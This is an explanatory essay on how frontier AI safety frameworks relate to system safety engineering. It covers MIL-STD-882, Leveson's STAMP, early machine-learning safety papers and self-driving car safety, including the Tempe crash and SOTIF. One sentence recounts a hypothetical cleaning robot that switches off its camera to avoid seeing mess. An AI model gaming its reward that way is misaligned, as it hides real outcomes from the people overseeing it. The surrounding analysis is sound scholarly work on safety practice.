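# How frontier AI safety practice rediscovered system safety engineering

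## System safety engineering and frontier safety frameworks: the background

System safety engineering is the discipline of finding and controlling the conditions that can lead to serious harm, across a whole system and throughout its life. Engineers on the American missile programmes developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, and NASA adopted it soon afterwards. Since 2023, several frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published policies for managing severe risks from their models. These policies and the research around them use old engineering terms such as "safety case", "defense in depth" and "risk tolerance". Some safety engineers and academics object that the companies took up these ideas late, changed what they mean, and made little use of the standards and accident research behind them.

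### From missile silos to a military standard

Most formal safety engineering dates from the years after the Second World War. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson recounts in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) that several industries developed separate approaches in parallel because they had different problems to solve. Aircraft makers set a reliability target for each component so that the whole aircraft would meet the regulator's permitted failure rate, and they learned from each crash. Nuclear engineers put several independent barriers between the reactor and the public. Chemical firms, under pressure from insurers, worked on preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. All of these industries could rely on experience because their designs or main hazards changed slowly.

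The missile builders had no such experience. The Air Force had long blamed most of its aircraft accidents on pilots, but a missile has no pilot. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet of 71 missiles becoming operational, four blew up in their silos. In one silo, the designers had planned the elevator's counterweights only for raising a fueled missile, and nobody had considered that the crew would have to lower it, still fueled, if it wasn't launched. The drive mechanism failed in the last five feet of the descent, and the missile fell. Each engineer on these projects was responsible for the safety of one part, and problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed. Repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the whole system and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service.

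The Minuteman missile was the first weapon with a system safety programme written into its contract. In 1969 the Defense Department issued MIL-STD-882, its general standard for such programmes. The standard replaced what engineers called "fly-fix-fly" (fly, crash, correct the cause, fly again) with analysis before the first flight. According to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000), a 1977 revision added estimates of each hazard's probability and made accepting risk part of the process.

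Nuclear power contributed probabilistic risk analysis, in which engineers estimate how likely each contributing failure is and combine the estimates into a risk figure for the whole plant. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, credit the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr with the first formal frameworks of this kind. They emphasise his insistence that, in a democracy, technologists should estimate the risk and society should decide how much of it to accept.

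### Loss, hazard, risk and residual risk

A *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept. For a family with a small child and a swimming pool in the garden, the loss is that the child drowns.

Leveson defines a *hazard* as a state of the system that will lead to a loss when it meets a particular set of worst-case conditions in the surroundings, as quoted in Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). By this definition, the hazard is that the child can reach the water while no adult is watching. In everyday speech, a hazard is any potential source of harm, which would include the pool itself. Leveson's narrower definition is useful because it identifies a state that the parents can prevent.

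*Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The parents can remove the hazard by filling in the pool, or lower the risk with a fence and a self-closing gate. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after that. Someone may prop the gate open, and there may be another way into the garden that nobody has thought of. The Air Force Safety Agency includes such unidentified risk in residual risk, and warns against confusing residual risk with the risk that managers have knowingly accepted.

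MIL-STD-882 rates risk on a grid of severity and probability. In the 2012 edition, summarised in *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), engineers place each hazard in one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels. The worst category covers any death and any loss above $10 million, and a hazard in that category rates as a medium risk even when its probability is "improbable". The same edition dropped the term "residual mishap risk". Programmes had used the term to accept a risk once and "close" the hazard, and then stopped looking for ways to reduce the risk further.

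### Three models of how accidents happen

Engineers look for different things depending on how they think accidents happen. The oldest model is a chain of events. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates it with a tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures under its operating pressure, and fragments injure someone nearby. Because each event causes the next, engineers can prevent the injury by breaking the chain at any point, such as by keeping moisture out, using thicker metal, or putting a screen around the tank. Fault trees and most other traditional methods use this model. To assign probabilities to the events, analysts have to treat failures as random, which is reasonable for a corroding tank but much less so for software or people.

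Around 1990, the British psychologist James Reason offered a second picture, soon called the "Swiss cheese model". An organisation has several layers of defence, and every layer has holes, such as a faulty alarm or a skipped inspection. An accident happens when the holes line up. If three layers each independently miss one dangerous event in a hundred, only one event in a million gets past all three. This calculation no longer holds if a single cause can open holes in every layer at once. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) set the model aside as an older conception that treats failure as random. That seems a little unfair to Reason, who emphasised persistent weaknesses in management, but it fits how people often use the model.

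Leveson's own model, STAMP, starts from control instead of failure. A controller, which may be a pilot, a piece of software, a manager or a regulator, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller must keep the process within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and needs a model of the process's current state to do so. Accidents happen when control is inadequate because nobody specified the constraint, feedback is missing, or the controller's model no longer matches reality. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system rather than its parts. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) gives the example of a valve, which engineers can test for reliability but cannot meaningfully call "safe" until they know what it is connected to.

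A landing at Warsaw in September 1993 shows why the difference matters. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. Thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, are dangerous if they open in flight, so the designers included software that blocked them until the aircraft was on the ground. It detected a landing from the weight on the landing gear and the spin of the wheels. The aircraft touched down so lightly that the left leg did not compress far enough, and the wheels slid over the water instead of turning. The reversers and the spoilers on the wings came on about nine seconds late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and a crew member and a passenger died.

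Leveson and Thomas present a case like this and ask which component failed. None did, in the sense that the landing gear and the software both behaved as their designers had specified. An analyst who models the accident as a chain of events can list what happened but finds no broken part to strengthen. An analyst using STAMP would ask how the software could register the aircraft as "in the air" when it was already on the runway.

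Some examples in this literature are less clear. Leveson also cites the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999, as a case where each component worked as specified. The descent engines probably cut out 40 metres above the surface because the software mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for touchdown. But Casani, who had chaired the review board, said in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000) that no flight data confirmed this explanation and that the software was "not properly implemented". A sceptic could fairly call that an ordinary software fault.

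### The main families of standards

*System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, lists the steps of the MIL-STD-882 process: document the approach, identify the hazards, assess the risk, find measures to reduce it, apply them, verify that they work, have the proper authority accept the remaining risk, and keep track of all this for the life of the system. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high risk goes to the service's acquisition executive. The Pentagon turned against military standards in the 1990s, and Leveson describes the version of MIL-STD-882 that came back afterwards as watered down.

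IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant. Its users must work out how much each function must reduce risk, assign the function one of four safety integrity levels, and develop it with matching rigour. ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Carmakers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often drivers are in situations where it could occur, and how well they could control it. The rating determines how strict the development must be. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, so it does not cover a car that misinterprets the road while all its parts work as designed.

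### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to produce one, and four more have since joined them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counts twelve policies published by December 2025.

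Most frontier safety frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names a few ways its models could lead to catastrophe, usually by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or by automating AI research. For each, it defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, is the point at which a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company then tests its models, and if one reaches a threshold, the company puts tighter limits on what users can get out of it and guards its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) more closely against theft. Many companies also promise to stop if these safeguards are not ready.

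| Shared element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Set times or intervals for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

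The counts show only whether a policy has a passage on the subject, and METR notes that the policies differ substantially. All twelve companies in the table promise some safeguards and some oversight, but fewer say what would make them stop. The policies also change quickly. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. The policies are no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

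The frameworks have a different starting point from MIL-STD-882. A system safety engineer starts with the losses and works back to the states of a particular system that could produce them, whereas the companies start mostly with what a model can do, before anyone has settled where people will use it. Their threat models, which sketch plausible paths from an ability to a catastrophe, come closest to a hazard analysis. None of the nine shared elements is a figure for how much harm would be tolerable.

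### The charge

Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". In engineering, they argue, safety means freedom from intolerable risk in a defined setting. AI developers use the word for alignment, which means making a model pursue the aims people intend, or for limits on dangerous capabilities, and neither shows whether a given system is safe in a given use. They also object that the companies now decide how much risk is tolerable, a decision Starr reserved for society. Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, attribute the problem to a mistaken belief that AI is so new that safety concepts "must be reinvented from scratch". Dobbe, at Delft University of Technology, wrote in January 2022 that the lessons of system safety "have yet to be absorbed" in AI research and policy. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York and colleagues,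 who come from the assurance profession, have criticised the AI version of the safety case.

These critics have different targets and draw on different traditions. Dobbe wrote before any frontier safety framework existed, with policing software and welfare fraud detection in mind, while Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly worried about military uses. Khlaaf and Myers West also fault the companies for offering no quantified risk thresholds, whereas Leveson, whose work informs both Dobbe and Kroll and colleagues, warns that probability estimates breed complacency when they leave out design errors and bad management. A company that published a target in deaths per year would partly answer Khlaaf and Myers West but might well draw Leveson's objection. System safety itself began as a break with established practice, when missile engineers found that the usual methods did not suit a new technology,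 so AI companies' departure from older methods is not in itself a fault.

The charge combines three questions whose answers may differ. The first is whether the borrowing was late, which depends on when AI researchers took up the engineering literature and how widely people were already using AI systems by then. The second is whether it was distorted, which has to be judged practice by practice, because a company may have kept the meaning of one term and lost that of another, and some of the changes may be sensible adaptations. The third is whether it mattered, and a firm answer would need cases in which the older methods would have caught something that the newer ones missed.

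## Safety engineering ideas in AI safety writing, 2016–2023

By the time Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, AI researchers had been writing about accidents, safety margins and hazards for at least seven years, and some of them had read Leveson. The charge that AI developers made little reference to engineering sources is accurate for only some of this writing.

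### Accidents as design errors

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out what became a standard list of accident problems in machine learning. The six researchers who wrote it worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Dario Amodei later became chief executive of Anthropic. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had some task in mind and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, had the right objective but no practical way to check it often, or let the system learn from poor data.

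The running example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an office cleaning robot. It knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't account for vases. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera. It may try a new mopping technique on an electrical socket, or bring a harsh cleaning product that worked well on a factory floor into the office.

The vase example is close to a point Leveson had argued for years. In the passage Dobbe quotes, she attributes nearly all serious software accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. A robot that breaks a vase while moving a box has carried out a flawed requirement perfectly. Amodei and colleagues seem to have reached this point independently, since their 170 references include neither Leveson nor any safety standard. They do remark that such accidents arise "in almost any engineering discipline", but they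 cite only a 2015 blog essay by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's six authors.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) draws more on control theory and formal verification than on system safety engineering. It borrows reachability analysis from control theory, which lets a system pursue its objective only while a known cautious policy could still bring it back to safety. It also praises the mathematical verification of the American aircraft collision avoidance system, but adds that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning.

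Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a departure from what the designer intended, whereas in system safety, stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, whether or not the designer expected it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper from 2020, tests Amodei and colleagues' list of safety problems against real cases. One is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from training on patient records, so it was trained on medical guidelines and journal articles instead. Then a new cancer drug won fast approval on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The centre closed the project before any doctor had used the tool to treat a patient. Amodei and colleagues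 would call this a problem of "scalable oversight", where the true objective takes too many resources to check. Raji and Dobbe think the first question should have been whether machine learning suited the job at all.

In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the automation at any time but had come to rely on it too much. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved on the road but rarely did. Both companies therefore had the kind of safeguard that AI researchers were proposing, but people didn't use it. A list of faults in objectives and training data leaves out failures of management oversight like Uber's.

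Raji and Dobbe overstate one detail when they write that American accident investigators declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the Tempe crash. Dobbe's later chapter explains more exactly that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and that the company's weak risk assessment and oversight, which the investigators traced to its culture, contributed. Raji and Dobbe also can't establish from a handful of chosen cases how often the original list fails, and Amodei and colleagues were proposing experiments rather than explaining crashes. Oddly, Raji and Dobbe don't cite Leveson either, relying instead on accident reports and psychological research into how people use automation.

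### Four routes to safety

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, had started from the engineering side a few months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. Varshney, who worked at IBM, defines safety as reducing two things: risk, which is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the probabilities themselves. The usual way to train a model deals only with the first. It selects the model h with the lowest average loss over m training examples:

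R(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the model's input in example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and L measures how far the model's answer is from yᵢ. The average loss is a poor guide to how the model will perform on a rare kind of patient missing from the examples, and L measures prediction error rather than injury. These limitations matter a great deal in medical diagnosis or prison sentencing, but hardly at all in choosing which news story a website shows first.

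Varshney drew remedies from a 2008 article in which Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson compared safety measures across industries and found four main approaches.

| Route to safety | Example from engineering | Varshney's version for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keep hydrogen out of an airship | Use models that people can interpret, and drop inputs that don't cause the outcome |
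| Safety reserves | Build a part to bear more than its expected load | Limit how far the model can fall short in the worst conditions |
| Safe failure | Fit a fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | Let the model decline a case and pass it to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Carry out audits, train staff, post warnings | Design software that guides its users, and open code and data to inspection |

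The first two routes mean something different in machine learning than in traditional engineering. Taking out the hydrogen removes the fire hazard, whereas an interpretable model can still make errors, though they are easier to find. A mechanical safety factor is the load that breaks a part divided by the load engineers designed it for, so a larger factor is safer. Varshney's factor is the model's risk under some set of conditions divided by the risk of the best possible model for those conditions. If the best possible model would misdiagnose 2% of a hospital's patients and the actual one misdiagnoses 6%, the factor is 3. It is sensible for designers to keep this factor small, but doing so doesn't create a safety reserve.

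Varshney treats safe failure more carefully than much later writing does. A model commonly declines cases close to the boundary between two answers. In regions with no training examples, that boundary's position is little more than a guess, so the model can be wrong even about a case far from it. Varshney advises always sending rare combinations of features to a person, however confident the model appears.

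Most of the scheme's readers worked outside the companies that later wrote frontier frameworks. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) repeated the four routes and warned that explaining an opaque model afterwards doesn't make it inherently safe, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used the same routes to organise methods for self-driving cars. It judged inherently safe AI to be far off and concentrated on safe failure and safety margins.

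Varshney's paper has only twenty references, none of them to Leveson's work or a safety standard. It covers a model's predictions and leaves the rest of the system to future work. Varshney also mentions but sets aside the engineers' distinction between nominal safety, which means meeting the rules, and substantive safety, which is how the system performs over the years.

### Leveson in machine learning papers

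Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* had entered the machine learning literature by September 2021, when *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cited it. The paper had co-authors at OpenAI and Google, and two of the four, John Schulman of OpenAI and Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. It divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider setting, and drew the four as slices of Swiss cheese. It took a scheme of risk levels from a Pentagon review, and drew on research on nuclear plants and aircraft carriers for the point that operators need early warnings but stop listening if there are too many false alarms.

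Hendrycks and colleagues make little use of Leveson's book. They cite it for an estimate, from Frola and Miller's 1984 report on military aircraft, that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. System safety engineers take this as a reason to analyse hazards before settling the design, but Hendrycks and colleagues use it to argue for starting a research field early, which the estimate supports only loosely.

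Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that software safety methods should not be expected to work for machine learning, just as methods designed for electromechanical hardware did not work for software. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, a short patch can't correct them, they don't divide into separate modules, and models develop abilities that nobody planned. Kroll and colleagues cite "Hendrycks et al., 2021", probably this paper, as an example of the mistaken belief that safety has to start again from nothing. This criticism is too harsh, because Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that researchers cannot rely "exclusively" on earlier practice, and they borrowed from it throughout.

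The argument Hendrycks and colleagues make still has a gap. Leveson developed STAMP partly because methods that look for broken components had failed on software. STAMP deals with control and feedback, so unreadable weights hinder an analyst using it less than they hinder someone inspecting code. Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss this. For the older methods, they cite a manual on failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail.

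Of the machine learning papers discussed here, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is the strongest counterexample to the charge of "little reference". Hendrycks and Mazeika complained that AI safety writing relied on "inchoate hazard analysis", and offered a guide to analysing existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently cut short humanity's potential. They adapted Leveson's diagram of how an organisation keeps a hazardous operation under control. They warned against looking for a single root cause, and listed safety culture, poor maintenance and commercial pressure among the things that contribute to accidents. Their design principles include defense in depth, redundancy, and giving each agent only the permissions it needs. Besides three works by Leveson, they cite the sociologist Charles Perrow on "normal accidents" and the chemical engineer Trevor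 Kletz.

Even so, some of the borrowed terms have shifted. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm" and give Leveson's book as one of two sources. Leveson's own definition is narrower: a state of the system that designers can try to rule out. They then break risk down like this:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean that the terms interact, not that they are literally multiplied. The owner of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals, build far from the nearest town, or give workers protective clothing, and each step reduces a different term.

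One paper measures reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% gives one nine and 99.99% gives four. If existential catastrophes arrive at random and at a constant rate, each extra nine makes the expected time until one occurs ten times longer. The arithmetic is correct, but it needs a value for p, which nobody can determine for a system whose main hazards are still unknown. The measure also fits poorly with the paper's statement, taken from Leveson, that safety emerges from a whole system of people and technology.

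The guide ends with "X-Risk Sheets", a tool for researchers to assess how their papers affect existential risk. A company preparing to release a product would have found useful vocabulary in the guide, but no procedure for working out how that product could cause harm.

### Leveson's seven lessons applied to AI

Dobbe's 2022 chapter is the most complete attempt in this period to bring system safety to AI. It takes seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* and draws an implication for AI from each.

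| Leveson's lesson | Consequence for AI, according to Dobbe |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including the people and institutions around the model |
| Chains of events cannot adequately describe accidents | Set safety constraints on technical and social parts alike, and decide who enforces them |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | State the safety conditions openly instead of folding them into the model's objective |
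| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Keep the designers', operators' and affected people's understanding of the system in step |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include the software, its suppliers and its cloud platform in the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Watch the system in use through audits, investigations and incident reports |
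| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build an organisation in which people can report problems without fear |

Dobbe explicitly directs the first lesson at *Concrete Problems* and illustrates it with software that predicts where crimes will occur. A developer can test the model's outputs for bias and correct them. But if officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, those arrests become the next round of training data, and the bias returns. The developer can see this only by defining the system to include the police.

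The third lesson comes with a practical tool, a list of four things a person or system needs to control a process: a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Dobbe applies the list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, aided by a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of the families fell into heavy debt, and some lost their homes. The system could act on the process because it influenced decisions, but it worked from illegitimate inputs, had no model of how an accusation affects a family, and had no constraint to prevent unjustified accusations.

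The fourth lesson gives three design principles: operators should have more than one way to keep the system safe, be able to act in small steps with feedback after each, and be able to notice and reverse a mistake before it does damage. The sixth lesson draws on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that defences tend to gradually weaken under pressure to cut costs. He thought this drift was predictable enough for managers to watch for it.

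Dobbe's fifth lesson comes closest to frontier AI. The strength of materials limits what an engineer can build, but a programmer can keep adding functions until nobody understands the result, which Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". In Leveson's view, the worst accidents happen when nobody has decided what the software should do or must never do. Dobbe saw large language models as an extreme case and called them "unsafe by design" ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

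Dobbe examined all of these failures after they happened. A proper model of the process would plausibly have revealed the danger to Dutch families, but almost any method looks good in hindsight, and the chapter contains no case in which someone used the method beforehand and prevented the harm. Dobbe warns in the conclusion that it would be "naive" to expect these strategies to transfer easily, because the flexibility of AI makes it hard to write a good process model at all. Trying to write one may still be worthwhile if it leads an organisation to decide against using AI for a particular job.

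### Proposals for companies in 2023, and what reached policy

Two proposals in 2023 addressed the problem of assessment more directly. Heidy Khlaaf, later one of the critics at AI Now, had co-written OpenAI's 2021 study of its programming model Codex, which included a hazard analysis. In March 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits published Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that Khlaaf proposed using STPA to study behaviour that arises when the parts of an AI system interact. A week later, Trail of Bits announced an assessment service that combined safety and security methods in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023).

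In comments to a US government agency, Trail of Bits cited Khlaaf's paper and argued that accountability can work without legal standards only if developers commit to specific claims about a system and support them with an argument that covers the role of each subsystem. Together, the claims and argument would resemble a safety case.

In July 2023, Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Its intended readers were companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities. Koessler and Schuett did not think the ten techniques would be enough for catastrophic risks, but they thought companies "should not skip the straightforward step" of looking at what other industries do. Mylius counts both writers, along with Dobbe, among those who made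 the case for STPA.

Anthropic's framework appeared two months later, followed by those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The methods in such documents are a better test of influence than the footnotes, because a company can follow a method without citing the person who devised it. Mylius examined the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had in force in 2025, and OpenAI's from 2024. The frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to find hazards, but none describes a systematic procedure. Most of these are later editions, so a company could have started with a systematic method and then dropped it, but that seems unlikely because the policies have otherwise grown more detailed.

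Other ideas from this literature have counterparts in company policy. The safeguards and oversight in the frameworks resemble the layered defences and monitoring that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. The companies may not have taken these ideas from this literature, though, since computer security has long used layered defences too.

A researcher at OpenAI had co-authored a paper citing Leveson two years before the first framework, and Khlaaf had worked on an OpenAI study before proposing STPA for AI in general, so access to the literature was not the obstacle. Amodei and colleagues, Varshney, and both of the papers led by Hendrycks cite none of the formal standards (MIL-STD-882, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262). The charge of "little reference" to standards therefore holds for the main machine learning papers of the period. The same charge about accident research holds for 2016 but much less for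 2022. By then, the missing piece was a procedure that a company would actually run on its own system.

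## Automated driving: from road testing to SOTIF and UL 4600

Developers of self-driving cars needed such a procedure several years before frontier AI developers did, because the car industry's main safety standard did not fit software that learned from data. In the 2010s, companies mostly cited the miles their test cars had driven as evidence of safety. Engineers then wrote SOTIF, a standard for cars that misjudge the road when nothing has malfunctioned, and UL 4600, which requires a safety case. A safety case is a kind of structured argument that frontier AI companies have since borrowed.

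### The arithmetic of test miles

By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its cars had been in 11 crashes, none fatal. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013.

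Suppose that a fleet has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. It then gets through n miles without a fatal crash with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. A developer who wants to claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F needs a long enough clean record that a fleet with rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of matching it:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

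When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so taking logarithms gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles would take about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05), or about 3.00, divided by the death rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

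Because −ln(0.05) is close to 3, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can claim a death rate below 1%. Google could claim from its 1.3 million miles only that its cars killed fewer than about 230 people per 100 million miles, a limit about 200 times the human rate.

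| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

Road testing can therefore show how often cars cause common harms but not how often they cause deaths, at least before a company puts its cars on sale. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety".

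The formula also assumes that F stays the same. Developers often update their software and move into new cities, and they can count the old miles only if they can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to an engineers' mailing list objected that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so they already have some confidence in it, and driving adds to that. To see how much the initial confidence matters, suppose the car is either ten times safer than human drivers or three times more dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, a developer who began 90% sure that it was safer can be 99.5% sure, while one who began 10% sure can be only 72% sure. The initial confidence has to come from engineering work, and in 2016 the industry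 had no agreed way to present that work.

### What the investigators found in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The operator's phone use and Uber's lax supervision explain only part of the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

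| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
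| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for a second because Uber's engineers were worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. They relied on the operator to step in during that second, but the software gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make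 it less severe.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. Each of these responses followed from the design.

Uber had also removed two layers of protection. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the car's radar and Uber's might interfere. When a British research centre repeated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

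The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no manager working only on safety, and no formal safety plan. The NTSB assessed the division against the four parts of a safety management system, a scheme from aviation, and found deficiencies in all of them: policy, risk management, checks that the controls work, and training and communication.

Uber appears to have known about the hazard before the crash. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing mid-road and were trained for it. A hazard analysis involving both operators and software engineers would very probably have exposed the gap. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian.

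### Safe without faults: SOTIF

ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, so it was of little use in a case like Tempe. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace this limit to the standard's definitions. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but counts a hazard only if it comes from "malfunctioning behaviour", a departure from what the designers intended. Under the standard, dangerous behaviour is therefore not a hazard if the designers intended it.

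This limit made sense for older cars because engineers know what a brake or an airbag should do, so the main danger is that it fails to do it. The standard's rating for how well drivers could control a hazard also loses its meaning when there is no driver.

The International Organization for Standardization issued a preliminary standard for the missing hazards in January 2019 and a full one, ISO 21448, in June 2022. In its introduction, ISO (2022) acknowledges that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". The new standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. A functional insufficiency may be a gap in the specification, such as an omitted road sign, or a technical limit, such as a camera's range. It creates a hazard when the car encounters a *triggering condition*. For example,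 an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a car ahead and brake on an open motorway.

In these terms, Uber's specification had a gap because it left out people crossing mid-road. The software's unstable classification was a technical limit, and a woman walking a bicycle across the road was the triggering condition. ISO concedes that one could call such insufficiencies systematic faults, so the boundary between the two standards is partly conventional. In practice, SOTIF differs by making engineers question the intended behaviour itself.

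SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car handles the scenario safely | Area 2: engineers know that the scenario can cause dangerous behaviour |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered the scenario, but the car would handle it | Area 3: nobody has considered the scenario, and the car would behave dangerously |

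Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. If a test driver finds that the car doesn't recognise a person carrying a large sheet of glass, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. The engineers can then improve the sensors, change the software or keep the car away from places where it happens. The scenario moves to area 1 once the car handles it safely. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario in area 3 may matter more than hundreds of rare ones.

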